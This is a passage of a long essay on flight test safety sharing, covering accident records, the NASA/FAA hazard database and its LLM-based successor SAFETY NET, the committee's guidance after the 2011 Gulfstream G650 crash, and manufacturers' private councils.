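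Without such a count, nobody can tell whether flight test is getting safer. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of flying, and flight test lacks reliable figures for either. Official statistics are little help:

- Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2025) excludes test flights, along with other flights that carry no passengers, cargo or mail.
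- The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2024) combines test flights with demonstration and ferry flights.

By contrast, *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025), from the US government and industry group GAJSC, could estimate a rate of 0.60 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in American general aviation (mostly private and business flying) and compare it with a target of 0.92.

Counting the rows in the Houle index does not give the number of accidents. The crash of an Airbus A330 in June 1994 has four rows because the file contains four documents about it. A helicopter crash appears under both 10 September and 9 October 1996, probably because someone read 9/10 in two ways. The index also includes air show crashes and a delivery flight, which some people would not count as flight test.

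Crowdsourcing could correct these errors but would not reveal how many test flights companies make. If accidents fell from 15 in one period to 10 in the next while the number of test flights halved, the accident rate would have risen by a third. The fall could also easily be chance, because by the usual statistical standard 15 accidents are consistent with a long-run average of between about 8 and 25 per period. Even with a perfect list, it would take many years to tell whether the workshops, papers and podcasts were reducing accidents. The list would be useful sooner for Houle's original purpose, helping a team find the accident that resembles its next test.

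### Whether to guess at causes

On 9 August 2023 Vertical Aerospace's VX4, a British electric prototype designed to take off and land vertically, crashed at Cotswold Airport after a power unit failure. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated. By November the company had publicly described the sequence of failures that led to the crash.

In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 23-11* (2023), Jones wrote that this had outraged some people, including the NTSB. He added that SETP had taken "a deliberate stance to disallow speculation about accident causes", while the Air Safety Institute, which makes safety videos for pilots, arguably encourages it. Jones sided with the institute, arguing that speculation is part of the scientific method and that a profession that forbids it loses its benefits.

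He did not distinguish between outsiders guessing from a video and Vertical reporting what it had found in data from its own aircraft. A company's account may be selective, since the company has investors to reassure and investigators have not yet checked its story, but it is available sooner than the official findings. The AAIB still had the case open in March 2024, seven months after the crash. Taylor Oxford estimated in the same newsletter that hundreds of companies had designs for aircraft of this kind, and a competitor with a similar propulsion system would want to know about the failure before its next flight.

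Guesses by outsiders are harder to defend. Jones admitted in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 22-04* (2022) that he reacts emotionally to news of a crash and sometimes rushes to judgment. An early theory can persist after the evidence contradicts it, or blame a crew who died and cannot answer. Companies might also share less with colleagues they expect to theorise publicly about their accidents.

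Houle's files contain an example of both the value and the risk of sharing an early explanation. After a YF-22 fighter prototype crashed at Edwards in April 1992, *Aviation Week* reported that the pilot had abandoned a landing with the afterburner on, while the engine nozzles were steering the aircraft and the landing gear was retracting. Officials believed nobody had tried that combination before, and an executive speculated that it was a hidden problem. A team with a similar aircraft could have avoided the combination until it knew more, and would have lost little if the executive was wrong. But the index lists no later report on the crash, so someone who opens the file today will find the executive's guess but not whether the investigators agreed.

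Guesses are therefore safer as a list of things to check than as an explanation of what happened, and someone needs to add the official finding later. SETP could allow guesses on those terms without inviting its members to assign blame. A company would still take a legal risk by putting guesses about its own mistakes in writing.

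## The Flight Test Safety Database, 2001 to 2026

The Flight Test Safety Database was a free NASA website of test hazard analyses, the pages that teams write before risky tests. It held hazards and precautions without the accidents behind them, though people often call it a lessons-learned database. Houle's files, by contrast, describe accidents and mostly leave readers to work out the precautions.

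### Two government projects become one

The FAA's part of the project goes back to its 1997 order on risk management in certification test flights. By 2001 the agency had a database for its own testers.

NASA started a separate research project, funded by its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. Staff at its Dryden Flight Research Center in California asked the flight test community what it needed. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *2004 FTSW Program* (2004) lists a talk on "The NASA Flight Test Safety Database" by Dryden's Bart Henwood and a colleague from the company AS&M. NASA and the FAA later merged their projects and shared the cost of the website.

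The Flight Test Safety Committee had meant to build such a database itself, and its charter, printed in the 2004 programme, committed it to "develop, implement, and maintain" one. NASA and the FAA were better placed to do the work because they had budgets and technical staff, but the records ended up on a government computer that the committee did not control.

More than a year before the launch, Dryden contracted the National Test Pilot School in Mojave, California, to help collect material for the database. The school asked FAA certification offices and civil aircraft manufacturers for their test safety data. This was a sensible way to begin, since a busy engineer is more likely to answer a direct request than to look for a submission form.

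### How the database worked

The website opened to the public on 16 April 2007. NASA announced that the database already covered the test manoeuvres in Part 25 of the FAA's regulations, which applies to large transport aeroplanes. For each manoeuvre, the project aimed to record the hazards, the level of risk and the procedures for reducing it. Users could search the records and print or save them. Nobody had to follow the advice, and the material was in the public domain. Henwood stressed that the database was for trained professionals who could apply a general entry to a particular aircraft and test.

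Starting from the regulations suited established types of aircraft but helped less with new types, for which regulators had not yet settled the tests. In June 2020, the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter was still reporting on a European proposal for how makers of vertical take-off aircraft could show that they met the rules.

To protect contributors, reviewers checked all industry data for trade secrets before adding it, and the database left out any reference to specific accidents or near misses. NASA did not say who the reviewers were or what they removed.

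The second safeguard, NASA's ban on references to particular events, went further than the committee's own policy. The committee's 2004 mission statement said that the data must not reflect on the past "actions, incidents, or accidents" of members or their organisations, a standard that an anonymous account of a crash might have met. NASA's ban probably made it easier for companies to take part.

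It also removed much of what readers could learn from an accident. A hazard analysis could reduce the Britten-Norman Islander crash in Houle's files to "set a low wind limit". That is good advice, but a reader would not learn how the gust combined with the engine's slow run-down, or that the pilot had allowed for the delay and still crashed.

NASA nevertheless said in 2007 that the website would eventually become a forum for lessons learned, to prevent repeats of close calls and accidents. The two aims were hard to reconcile, because an accident rewritten as general advice looks much like another hazard analysis.

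### Why so few people contributed

A status briefing in 2014, seven years after the launch, reported that submissions were few and slow to arrive. The database contained almost nothing but hazard analyses, and its managers had postponed the lessons-learned part until they could fund it.

Lack of money explains why the lessons-learned part never got going, but it is a weaker explanation for the shortage of hazard analyses, which companies were writing anyway. A better explanation is that contributors got little in return. Engineers and perhaps lawyers had to spend time clearing an analysis for release, yet a company could read everyone else's analyses without submitting any. Contributors also got no public credit, because the entries, unlike workshop talks, did not name their sources.

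A members-only database could have required each company to contribute before reading other companies' entries. That might have produced more entries, but it would have shut out new companies with little to contribute, which are among those that most need the advice.

NASA had similar trouble with a collection for its own staff, the Lessons Learned Information System, so competition is not the whole explanation. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed NASA's programme and project managers and found that they did not routinely identify, collect or share lessons. In 2012 NASA's inspector general found that managers rarely consulted the system or added to it, although the agency's rules required them to.

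Those managers all worked for one agency, so they had much less reason to fear giving secrets to a rival. They were as short of time as everyone else, and perhaps doubted that a search would find anything useful. So removing the legal obstacles to sharing would not be enough to fill the flight test database or to get people to read it.

### Taylor Oxford's search for "battery"

Taylor Oxford tried to revive the database in 2023, when he was working on electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs). His account of the attempt, in the November issue of the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter, begins with an imagined conversation at an eVTOL company. One engineer asks how to deal with a hazard and another suggests asking an experienced colleague, but nobody there has tested anything like it.

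Tizi Bernard, a director of SFTE, had told Oxford that the society's technical council was considering reviving the database after several years of neglect. Oxford searched it for "battery" because he wanted advice about batteries that power the whole aircraft. The results were about stall-recovery parachutes, which might fail to open unless the crew had charged their batteries.

The search returned those records because they contained the word "battery". A better search engine might have filtered them out as irrelevant, but it could not have found advice that nobody had submitted. His one search could also have missed entries on electric propulsion that used other words, such as "electric motor". But Oxford concluded that eVTOL companies would have to supply the missing material themselves.

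Oxford made the case in a 20-minute presentation to a council of flight testers from eVTOL companies. They agreed the database was useful, but, as he had expected, a few doubted their employers would let them share information that might be proprietary. He did not say that any company had refused, so some of those testers may never have asked.

Oxford then approached Jen Uchida, the president of SFTE, who had worked on an electric aircraft project. She submitted some of its hazard analyses. When Oxford wrote his article, this was the only set his campaign had produced, and he asked readers for more.

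The procedure was simple. A contributor registered on the website and filled in a form, and other specialists then reviewed the analysis, which could take a few weeks. But the newsletter's editor warned that parts of the database might not be working properly, and some readers who were willing to help may have been unable to. Rogerson later said that the interface had been broken for much longer than he would have liked.

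The poor response to Oxford's appeal therefore has at least two possible causes. Companies may have refused permission to share analyses, or the form may have been broken, and nobody has published figures that would show how much each mattered. A working form might bring in analyses that engineers already had permission to share, but a new website would make little difference if companies were refusing permission.

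### How the website failed

The database had been unreliable for years. The Flight Test Safety Committee announced in its August 2020 newsletter that it would be down for extended maintenance. It was back by 2023, when Oxford used it, but went offline again, apparently in late 2024. A notice under *New Podcast Episode EP 74* on the committee's news page gave no date for its return.

Rogerson explained the problem at the Flight Test Safety Committee's workshop in May 2025. The FAA paid for the database and NASA ran it, so it had to meet the government's cybersecurity rules. The software was so old that upgrading it was almost impossible, and starting again would be easier.

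He called the shutdown a huge loss because many people used the database, though he gave no figures. At the same workshop, Oxford confirmed that his team at Honda used to consult it when researching hazards and no longer could. So at least one eVTOL team found the old records worth checking, even though they contained little about electric aircraft.

The records were still useful because the physical hazards had not changed, but the website had aged. Responsibility for it was split between one agency that paid for it and another that ran it, and the committee's members depended on both. Neither agency had replaced the website in time.

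A set of downloadable files would have been less convenient to search but much harder to lose. Houle's scanned folders, for example, need no special software. The hazard analyses were in the public domain and users could save them, so anyone with a full copy could have put them back online. The committee eventually obtained a copy, apparently through the FAA, but the community had no public database for about a year and a half.

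### SAFETY NET brings the records back

While the database was offline, the committee was building a search tool for the papers and videos on its website. The tool used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Ryan Bowers, the volunteer who built it, received the old hazard analyses around March 2026 and had a second tool ready for testing within two months.

Rogerson demonstrated both tools at the Flight Test Safety Committee's workshop that May. He staged the talk as a conversation with HAL 9000, the murderous computer from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked the audience to vote on a better name. Soon afterwards he announced that the hazard analyses were online again under the name SAFETY NET.

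The tools use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An ordinary chatbot relies heavily on what it absorbed in training, which may include unreliable material from the internet. With this method, the software gives the model relevant documents along with the user's question and tells it to base its answer on them. The committee did not have to train a model of its own. A search for hazard analyses goes like this:

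1. The tester selects the hazard analysis tool and types a question in ordinary language, such as what the risks of takeoff testing are.
2. The tool looks for relevant records in the committee's copy of the old database, and nowhere else.
3. Instructions that the tester does not see tell the model how broadly to interpret the question and what it must not do.
4. The tool lists each relevant analysis separately and explains why it might apply. If it finds none, it reports that.
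5. The tester opens the original analyses and decides which ones are useful.

The committee set the hazard tool to search more broadly than the tool for papers and videos. Rogerson reasoned that testers can easily discard an irrelevant hazard but may not think of a missing one. The choice is sensible because an extra record takes only a minute to read, while overlooking a hazard could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

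The two tools remain separate, and users switch between them with a menu. The tool for papers covers a copy of the resources on the committee's website, which should include Houle's accident files. To see a precaution beside an accident it might have prevented, a team still has to search both tools and make the connection itself.

### Why the tool does not write new analyses

SAFETY NET returns each old analysis exactly as it was in the NASA database, including some odd formatting that the committee still has to repair. If several analyses cover mid-air collisions, it lists them all without combining them. It does not write a new analysis for the tester's aircraft.

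Rogerson's reasons were that a language model could introduce a subtle error that mattered for safety, and that flight testers should do the critical thinking themselves. He left open the possibility of letting better models write analyses later.

Another advantage of keeping the originals is that specialists reviewed the analyses submitted to the old database, whereas nobody would have reviewed a new one that the model assembled from several of them. The new analysis might combine a precaution meant for a large jet with a speed suitable only for a small propeller aircraft, and still look reasonable.

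The model can still choose the wrong records or give wrong reasons for their relevance. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Guidelines for Use* warn that the search tool may invent information or sources, and that its answers may be incomplete or out of date. The committee accepts no responsibility for the results and urges users to have qualified experts check them before planning or flying a test. Opening the original record guards against invented sources, but it does not reveal records the tool has missed.

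### What it finds and what it costs

Rogerson estimated that in recent testing the tool had found 90 to 95% of the relevant analyses. He had seen it return an irrelevant one only once, so it was more likely to miss a relevant analysis than to return an irrelevant one. He did not say how many searches this covered or how the testers decided what was relevant. To measure reliably how many it missed, someone would have to read the whole database and list the relevant analyses before running each search.

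Even if the estimate is correct, a single search is not enough. Suppose ten analyses are relevant to a test and the tool has a 90 to 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would find all ten only about 35 to 60% of the time. A careful team would therefore repeat the search with different terms, for example by naming the manoeuvre, then the part that might fail, then the kind of accident it fears.

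The old keyword search has no comparable figure, so the estimate does not show how much better the new tool is. The new tool's clearest advantage is that testers do not have to guess the words an earlier author used. Someone who asks about losing control on the runway could find an entry that mentions only "directional control".

Rogerson's high-end estimate of the tool's running costs was about $350 a month, or $4,200 a year, using a more capable model such as Google's Gemini Pro. That excludes Bowers's pay as a contractor. Heavier use would raise the bill, but Rogerson said he would welcome that as a sign that people found the tool useful. He was still looking for ways to finance it.

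This is very cheap for a resource that government agencies had struggled to keep online, but it covers only searching records that other people collected years ago with the help of a government contract. Collecting and reviewing new records would take much more work.

### Still no way to add new records

At launch, SAFETY NET contained only the old database's analyses. Rogerson told the workshop that the next phase would let organisations submit new ones, with a way to remove identifying details. He wanted the process to take almost no effort. His announcement after the workshop still described it as a plan.

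An easier form would save engineers time, and removing the company's name automatically might reassure some lawyers. Neither change would settle whether the technical content was proprietary, which was the worry Oxford heard from the eVTOL companies. The committee will also need people to review submissions if it wants to keep the old standard, and Rogerson did not say who would do that.

The FAA's reports of unexpected events on its own test flights might provide some new material. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Cert Service Flight Test Risk Management*, an FAA speaker listed the sharing of safety reports among the topics for the next version of the agency's order on test risk. If the FAA shares its reports outside the agency, they would help fill the gap left by NASA's decision to leave out reports of real events.

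The most obvious shortage is still of records on electric aircraft. Rogerson said he did not think the old records had anything on them, even though Uchida had submitted her analyses in 2023. Her analyses may never have passed the review, the committee's copy may have left them out, or Rogerson may not have known about them. Repeating Oxford's search for "battery" in SAFETY NET would be a quick first check.

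## The guidance written after the 2011 Gulfstream G650 crash

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a new business jet still in testing, crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a one-engine takeoff test. The right wing stalled just above the runway, the aircraft rolled and ran off the side of the runway, and the two pilots and two flight test engineers aboard died in the fire. The pilots got no warning of the stall because Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground. The NTSB found in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) that the same wing had stalled on two earlier flights and that nobody had properly investigated either event.

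Much of the NTSB's criticism was about how Gulfstream organised its testing. The company had not updated its flight test manual in more than 12 years and gave new employees no training in it. About five years before the crash, Gulfstream had started building a safety management system for its demonstration flights, but it had not extended the system to flight test. A vice president attributed this to a lack of guidance written for flight test.

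Manufacturers test a new aircraft themselves before the FAA joins them for certification flights. The G650 crashed during this earlier phase, over which the FAA had no formal oversight, so the agency could not require manufacturers to use a better manual. The NTSB therefore asked the Flight Test Safety Committee to write the missing guidance. It considered the committee ideally placed to do so because the committee already published best practices and brought testers together every year. But manufacturers would be free to ignore the guidance, since neither the NTSB nor the committee could enforce it.

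### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB issued ten recommendations in October 2012. Seven of them covered three subjects on which the NTSB wanted both the committee and the FAA to act. The table summarises those seven, using the NTSB's web page about the accident, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight, Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation GVI (G650), N652GD*.

| Subject | Task for the committee | Task for the FAA |
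|---|---|---|
| Operating guidance | A-12-59: write guidance with the FAA that addresses the failings at Gulfstream, and encourage manufacturers to follow it | A-12-55: work on it with the committee |
| Safety programmes | A-12-60: write guidelines with the FAA, based on best practice in safety management, and encourage manufacturers to use them | A-12-56: work on them with the committee; A-12-57: then include them in the next revision of Order 4040.26, on test risk |
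| Airport rescue crews | A-12-61: encourage members to warn airports and fire crews about high-risk tests | A-12-58: tell airports that host flight tests why this matters |

The remaining recommendation to the FAA, A-12-54, was to warn manufacturers that a wing's maximum lift may be lower near the ground than in free air. Gulfstream received two recommendations. One, A-12-62, was to have independent experts audit its new safety management system before its next major certification programme. The other, A-12-63, was to tell other manufacturers and industry groups what it had learned from setting up that system.

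The advice about rescue crews came from the events at Roswell. Gulfstream had briefed the airport's firefighters on the aircraft, but had not told them that some tests were high risk or when those tests would take place. A fire lieutenant had offered to have a crew stand by on request, but Gulfstream never asked for one. Rescuers found three of the four victims out of their seats, so those three had survived the impact. The NTSB accepted that a faster response might not have saved them.

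### The committee's reply

The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, according to AOPA's *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations*, a news story from an American pilots' association. The committee sent what it called its initial response on 25 November 2014, more than two years after the recommendations. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), its chairman, Gerald Whites of Boeing, described three pieces of unfinished work:

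- For the operating guidance, the committee had written to manufacturers asking for best practices and procedures that they could share. It planned to put the material on the hazard database that NASA hosted by September 2015.
- For the safety programme guidelines, it was adapting two existing audit schemes to flight test, one of them from business aviation. It expected to finish trials by September 2015.
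- For the rescue crews, it would publish sample guides to test aircraft by March 2015. Several manufacturers already made such guides, which show firefighters how to get in and where the dangerous components are.

Whites also disclosed that the FAA had declined to co-author the letter to manufacturers, although the NTSB had asked the agency to work with the committee. He gave no reason. Two of the committee's directors worked for the FAA, and Whites still expected the agency to help collect and distribute the material. Perhaps the FAA worried that a letter from the regulator would look like a demand. But without the FAA's name on it, manufacturers could more easily leave the letter unanswered.

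Manufacturers also had reasons not to answer. The NTSB had noted that many considered their developmental testing procedures proprietary. At the Flight Test Safety Committee's 2024 workshop, Addison Tower, the FAA's liaison to the committee, said some companies had told him they had hundreds of hazard analyses but no time to remove the sensitive details. A few talks had dropped out of that year's programme because they had not got through company approval.

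Whites did not report what manufacturers had sent back. The committee had good access to Gulfstream's experience, though, because Thomas Huff, a Gulfstream employee, was a director by then. That access may have partly achieved what the NTSB wanted from recommendation A-12-63, but the NTSB's page on the crash lists no outcome for it.

### What the 2017 guidance recommends

The committee published its operational guidance in February 2017, almost six years after the crash and 17 months after its target date. The nine-page document covers staffing, planning, the conduct of tests, safety management and training. Several of its recommendations correspond closely to what went wrong at Gulfstream.

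One recommendation is to use "control gates", planned pauses at which specialists compare results with predictions before the team starts any test that depends on those results. Gulfstream had finished measuring the G650's minimum unstick speed (its slowest safe liftoff) more than three months before the next round of takeoff tests. Its procedures called for using those results to set the takeoff speeds, but its engineers instead worked backwards from the lowest climb speed the regulations allowed. The report on the earlier tests was still awaiting a supervisor's review when the aircraft crashed. Gulfstream later raised the target climb speed for that test from 135 to 150 knots. A control gate would have given the company a good chance of finding the mistake in time.

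The Flight Test Safety Committee also recommends deciding in advance who will watch each critical measurement, who may stop a test, and what words they will use to stop it. The wording matters because "abort" stops the manoeuvre in progress, while "terminate" could set off a system for ending the flight. Anyone who doubts the safety margin has "an absolute obligation" to call an abort.

The crew at Roswell had a limit on how far to raise the nose, but none of the engineers following the flight from a trailer was assigned to check it. One of them assumed the lead engineer on the aircraft, who was already running the test and monitoring the flight controls, was checking it.

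The same engineer planned the tests, analysed the data and wrote the reports, although Gulfstream's neglected manual assigned the analysis and reports to someone else. The committee advises companies to hold managers responsible for their staff's workload, track overtime, and limit working hours for everyone in flight test, not only the aircrew. It lets each company decide the number of hours.

The guidance also recommends an independent safety officer who reports to senior management and can stop a test. Gulfstream had abolished its chief safety officer's job in 2002 because, according to a senior vice president, there was not enough work. It created a similar post five months after the crash and issued a new manual in November 2011. Gulfstream made these changes years before the committee published its guidance, so the guidance was mainly useful to other organisations.

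The guidance is weakest on checking engineering calculations. The NTSB had listed this among the failings that the guidance should address, and had put the wrong takeoff speeds first in its finding of probable cause. The committee does not recommend that experts outside the responsible group check such figures before a test, though it does recommend rehearsing tests in a simulator. Rehearsal might have been enough to catch the error, since the NTSB thought that trying the speeds in Gulfstream's simulator would probably have shown that the aircraft could not achieve them.

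Better written procedures also might not have helped Gulfstream, which was ignoring the ones it had. Senior managers knew that the manual was out of date and did not act. The committee proposes making one person responsible for standards and training, so that they are not neglected when a test programme is busy. That is sensible, but managers would still have to appoint that person and listen to them.

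### The audit checklist and FAA Order 4040.26D

A safety management system has four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Test teams already did a good deal of risk management, but Gulfstream lacked assurance, which means checking that the precautions still work as testing goes on. Its safety review board had assessed the takeoff tests in October 2010 but did not meet again after either of the earlier stalls, and the company had no formal system for reporting such events. An audit checklist is meant to find gaps like these before they lead to an accident.

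The committee had put a version of its checklist online by February 2017. It wrote that flight test organisations were adapting and using the checklist, but did not name any. By 2024 it was considering certifying companies' safety management systems itself. Tower told that year's workshop that such a certificate could conceivably replace the FAA's own criteria for letting a company review test risks without the agency's direct involvement. Companies value that permission because it frees them from scheduling safety reviews around FAA staff, so the certificate would have given them some commercial reason to follow the committee's advice.

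A year later the project had stalled. At the Flight Test Safety Committee's 2025 workshop, Tower said that the FAA was nowhere near knowing what a self-audit should look like, and he offered to help the committee's audit group when it became active again. In May 2026 Rogerson told the committee's workshop that the checklist was almost done but on hold until the FAA released the next version of its order, 4040.26D. Each side therefore had a reason to wait for the other. The pause is understandable, because a checklist that conflicted with the FAA's order would be of little use, but the committee had originally expected to finish in September 2015.

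The FAA has also been slow to revise the order. The NTSB wanted the committee's guidelines included in the next revision, revision C, which came in October 2021. According to Tower, the NTSB called that version an unacceptable response to its recommendation, and the FAA added a chapter on safety management to revision D to satisfy it. In May 2025 the draft still needed one more internal review before the FAA would ask manufacturers for comments. In November 2025 the FAA still listed revision C as active. Rogerson's remark in May 2026 appears to be the latest public statement on revision D.

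The new chapter offers guidelines, not requirements. For example, it suggests that a company's safety policy could mention the "no vote", a crew member's right to refuse a test. The draft is stricter with companies that want to run their own risk reviews. Its 12 criteria for these companies include a trained safety officer, controls on fatigue and a confidential reporting system, much as the committee recommended in 2017. Taking part in the committee's workshop, or in SETP or SFTE, can also count as evidence that a company communicates openly.

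### Sharing under the draft order

Revision D would also affect how companies share lessons with each other. A company that runs its own risk reviews would need a process for telling the FAA about events that could recur on a certification flight. Tower's main reason was the safety of FAA crews, who board an aircraft without the months or years of experience that the company's testers have. He wanted only the safety reports that mattered for these flights.

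The FAA would ask for a company's permission before passing a report about its aircraft to a competitor or to other testers. This would protect the company, but its lawyers would still decide whether anyone else learned of the event. The agency would have more reports than it does now, but might not be able to share more of them.

In April 2024 a separate FAA rule made safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers that hold both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate. If such a manufacturer identifies a hazard, it must notify anyone who contributes to the safety of its products (an "interfacing person") and could address the hazard. Tower did not know whether a manufacturer would have to notify every competitor exposed to the same hazard, or how it would do so.

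The rule may also make reports harder to keep confidential. Tower said the law protects safety data from freedom-of-information requests if a company submits the data voluntarily and no regulation requires it. By requiring companies to report hazards, the FAA may have removed the protection that made them willing to report. Tower described this as having "kind of shot ourselves in the foot", and he was still working on the wording. A compulsory scheme could therefore produce less candid reports than a voluntary one, unless the law also protects compulsory reports.

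### Advice that nobody has to follow

It is hard to tell whether the committee's work satisfied the NTSB. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recommendation stays open until enough has been done to close it. Whites marked all three of the committee's tasks "open" in 2014, but that was the committee's view of its own progress. The NTSB's page on the crash lists the ten recommendations without their status. Tower's account of the response to revision C is the clearest evidence of what the investigators thought, but it concerns the FAA's part of the work.

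There is also no clear evidence that any manufacturer adopted the 2017 guidance, though some may have done so quietly. At the 2025 workshop, a speaker from Cirrus, which makes light aircraft, described building parts of the new FAA rule into the company's flight test work. The speaker asked the FAA to let test organisations meet the rule by following Order 4040.26. Cirrus might also use the committee's advice, but the documents it needed to satisfy were the FAA's.

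The FAA requires everyone who takes part in certification flight tests to follow its order. In *Release of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Order 4040.26C*, Gant and Tower directed the agency's flight test staff to start using revision C immediately. The committee had no such authority, so it could only post its guidance online and encourage people to read it.

The committee wrote guidance that no regulator had produced. Its directors in 2014 included employees of Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier, Bell, Gulfstream and Northrop Grumman. People from competing companies agreed on advice for a phase of testing that the FAA did not oversee, and they published it more than four years before revision C. The committee was slow, but the FAA took longer and, by Tower's account, still did not satisfy the NTSB. By February 2017 the committee had also posted a checklist for airport rescue crews and a reference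 card on aircraft safety equipment, which a test team could use straight away without revealing anything about its aircraft.

An enforceable rule might not have prevented the crash. Gulfstream already had a risk assessment process that the FAA had reviewed and found adequate for certification flights, and staff said they used the same process for the company's own tests. Even with this process, Gulfstream had not listed a stall at low altitude as a hazard of the test that killed the crew. A rule can make a company hold a safety review, but someone with the right knowledge still has to notice any hazards the review missed.

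The stronger criticism of the committee is that it has not found out whether its advice made any difference. It could ask manufacturers each year whether they have an independent safety officer, control gates and limits on working hours, and publish the totals without naming anyone. That would take far less work than writing another guidance document. If the survey found that few companies had adopted these measures, the FAA would have better grounds for requiring them.

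## Closed councils of manufacturers and electric aircraft companies

Makers of large aircraft also talk privately with one another through the Manufacturers Flight Test Council. Testers of electric aircraft have a council too, but anyone can join it, and its charter lets members share only non-proprietary information. Companies can speak more frankly in a private group, but outsiders learn only what the members choose to publish.

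### How rivals formed the manufacturers' council

Terry Lutz, a former Airbus test pilot, told the council's story in a talk that the Flight Test Safety Committee filmed in May 2026. At a symposium in Anaheim, California, in 2010, Paul Bolds-Moorehead of Boeing suggested that Boeing and Airbus give a joint presentation on flight testing. The two companies' heads of testing came to Anaheim a year later and agreed to form a "non-competitive group" to discuss common problems. Their teams visited each other and flew the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787.

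Personal ties between people at rival manufacturers helped. Fernando Alonso, who ran testing at Airbus, had worked for Douglas in Los Angeles as a young engineer. He had attended the French test pilot school with a man who now worked for Boeing, and he was friends with his counterpart at Embraer.

The cooperation began in public in March 2013, when Airbus and Boeing testers gave a joint talk in London on stalling airliners. AIN's *Simulators Still Not Accurate Enough On Stalls* (2013) reported their warning that simulators still lacked the data to reproduce a stall accurately. The Aeronautical Journal then published a paper by the four speakers.

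The council first met in Toulouse that October, with Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Gulfstream. Dassault, Bombardier and Textron joined later, and in 2021 the members invited ATR, which makes regional turboprops. The council's mission is to make the certification testing of large aeroplanes as safe as practical. It also wants regulators in different countries to align their rules.

Members hold a call every week and meet in person about once a year, and a different company hosts each time. Senior test pilots and engineers represent each company, and at the annual meeting they take questions from the host's testers. The council meets the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators every quarter.

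None of the three speakers mentioned a confidentiality agreement or any rule about what members may repeat. Dave Lewandowski, Bombardier's chief test pilot, said companies use many of the lessons internally and take an issue to the regulators when it needs a change in the rules. The FAA also wants to hear about safety events, but Lewandowski described these as events the members want to go over. There may be written terms that the speakers did not discuss on stage, but from their account the council seems to depend mostly on people who know and trust each other.

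### What the members have achieved together

The clearest benefit comes from pooling data into a set that no single company has. For example, regulators wanted manufacturers to show that aircraft that reduce or switch off their ice protection above about 30,000 feet could fly safely in high-altitude icing. That meant attaching artificial ice to a test aircraft and flying it to its maximum altitude. If a piece broke off, it could destroy an engine or leave the aircraft with ice on only one side.

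Several members compared their flight data and found no icing above about 37,000 feet. The council worked with an industry association and a group of engine icing specialists to define a smaller range of test conditions from the data. The European regulator accepted this range, and it is now in a published industry standard, so companies outside the council can use it.

Members also compared more than 40 years of tests of minimum control speed in the air, the slowest speed at which a pilot can keep control after an engine fails. In one version of the test, the crew suddenly cuts an engine while flying low and slow with the nose high. The pilot could press the wrong rudder pedal, and large modern engines do not tolerate repeated cuts well. Members found no case in which the sudden cut gave a higher speed than the steadier version of the test, so the sudden cut had never determined the speed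 printed in the flight manual. They have proposed replacing it with simulation and analysis. The FAA is interested, but wants one or two companies to present the method before it writes a policy.

Removing a dangerous test that adds no information would improve safety. But the companies that want to drop the test also hold the data, and the speakers did not say how many aircraft models they had compared. If they compared 50 models and found no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 models, the limit would be about 1%. Regulators can ask for those figures, but another manufacturer or an academic would struggle to check the claim.

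The council has had less success with stall training. It objects to the way airline pilots must practise full stalls in simulators, partly because some simulators model a stall badly. It would like the simulator to fly the manoeuvre while the pilot watches for the warning signs. Members have written to the FAA and commented on its guidance, but are still waiting for a response.

### The standard radio calls

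Each company has its own phrases for running a test, which can confuse new employees and visiting FAA crews. The council looked for a common set, but the existing lists were either too military or covered only the two pilots in the cockpit. So it wrote its own list, which the Flight Test Safety Committee put online in the spring of 2026.

The Manufacturers Flight Test Council's *Standard Calls for Flight Test Crews* is a short, non-binding document for communication between the aircraft and a control room. These are some of the calls the control room can make:

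| Call | When to use it | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | The control room is not ready to continue | Keeps the same speed and configuration |
| "Standby" | The crew has asked for feedback, but the engineers need more time | Waits |
| "Stop test" | The current test point should end, but there is no emergency | Pauses, and may stay at the test speed if there is enough altitude |
| "Abort, abort, abort" | There is an emergency | Recovers immediately and leaves discussion until the aircraft is safe |
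| "Push, push, push" | Usually, the wing has passed its angle limit in a stall test | Pushes the nose down and accelerates |

The document also gives reasons for its wording, which makes it easier for another company to adapt. It uses "abort" instead of "knock it off" because "abort" has fewer syllables and people can say it three times quickly. It calls for "standby" instead of silence because a crew that hears nothing cannot tell whether the radio has failed. The countdown to a manoeuvre is "3, 2, (pause), mark". The speaker releases the microphone instead of saying "one", which leaves a gap for someone to call an abort.

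The list gives "stop test" and "abort" only as calls from the control room and omits any equivalent for the flight crew. Under the Flight Test Safety Committee's 2017 guidance, anyone who doubts the safety margin must call an abort, so a company that adopts the list should probably add a call that engineers on board can make. A start-up that tests without a control room would need to change the list more.

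The council has asked for suggestions and hopes that test pilot schools will teach the calls. At the same workshop, Rogerson said in the Flight Test Safety Committee's annual update that "we as organizations try to use" the calls, so at least some companies have begun to adopt them.

### Whether one company's accident changed another's tests

The speakers gave no clear example of an incident at one member that changed testing at another. Lewandowski came closest, saying that Bombardier had "absolutely" used lessons from Boeing when it took two aircraft to test at high elevation the previous year. He did not say what the lessons were, what Bombardier changed, or whether anything had gone wrong at Boeing. He was more specific about a crew resource management course whose material Bombardier now uses in its own simulator training, but it was a regulator, the FAA, that gave council members the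 course.

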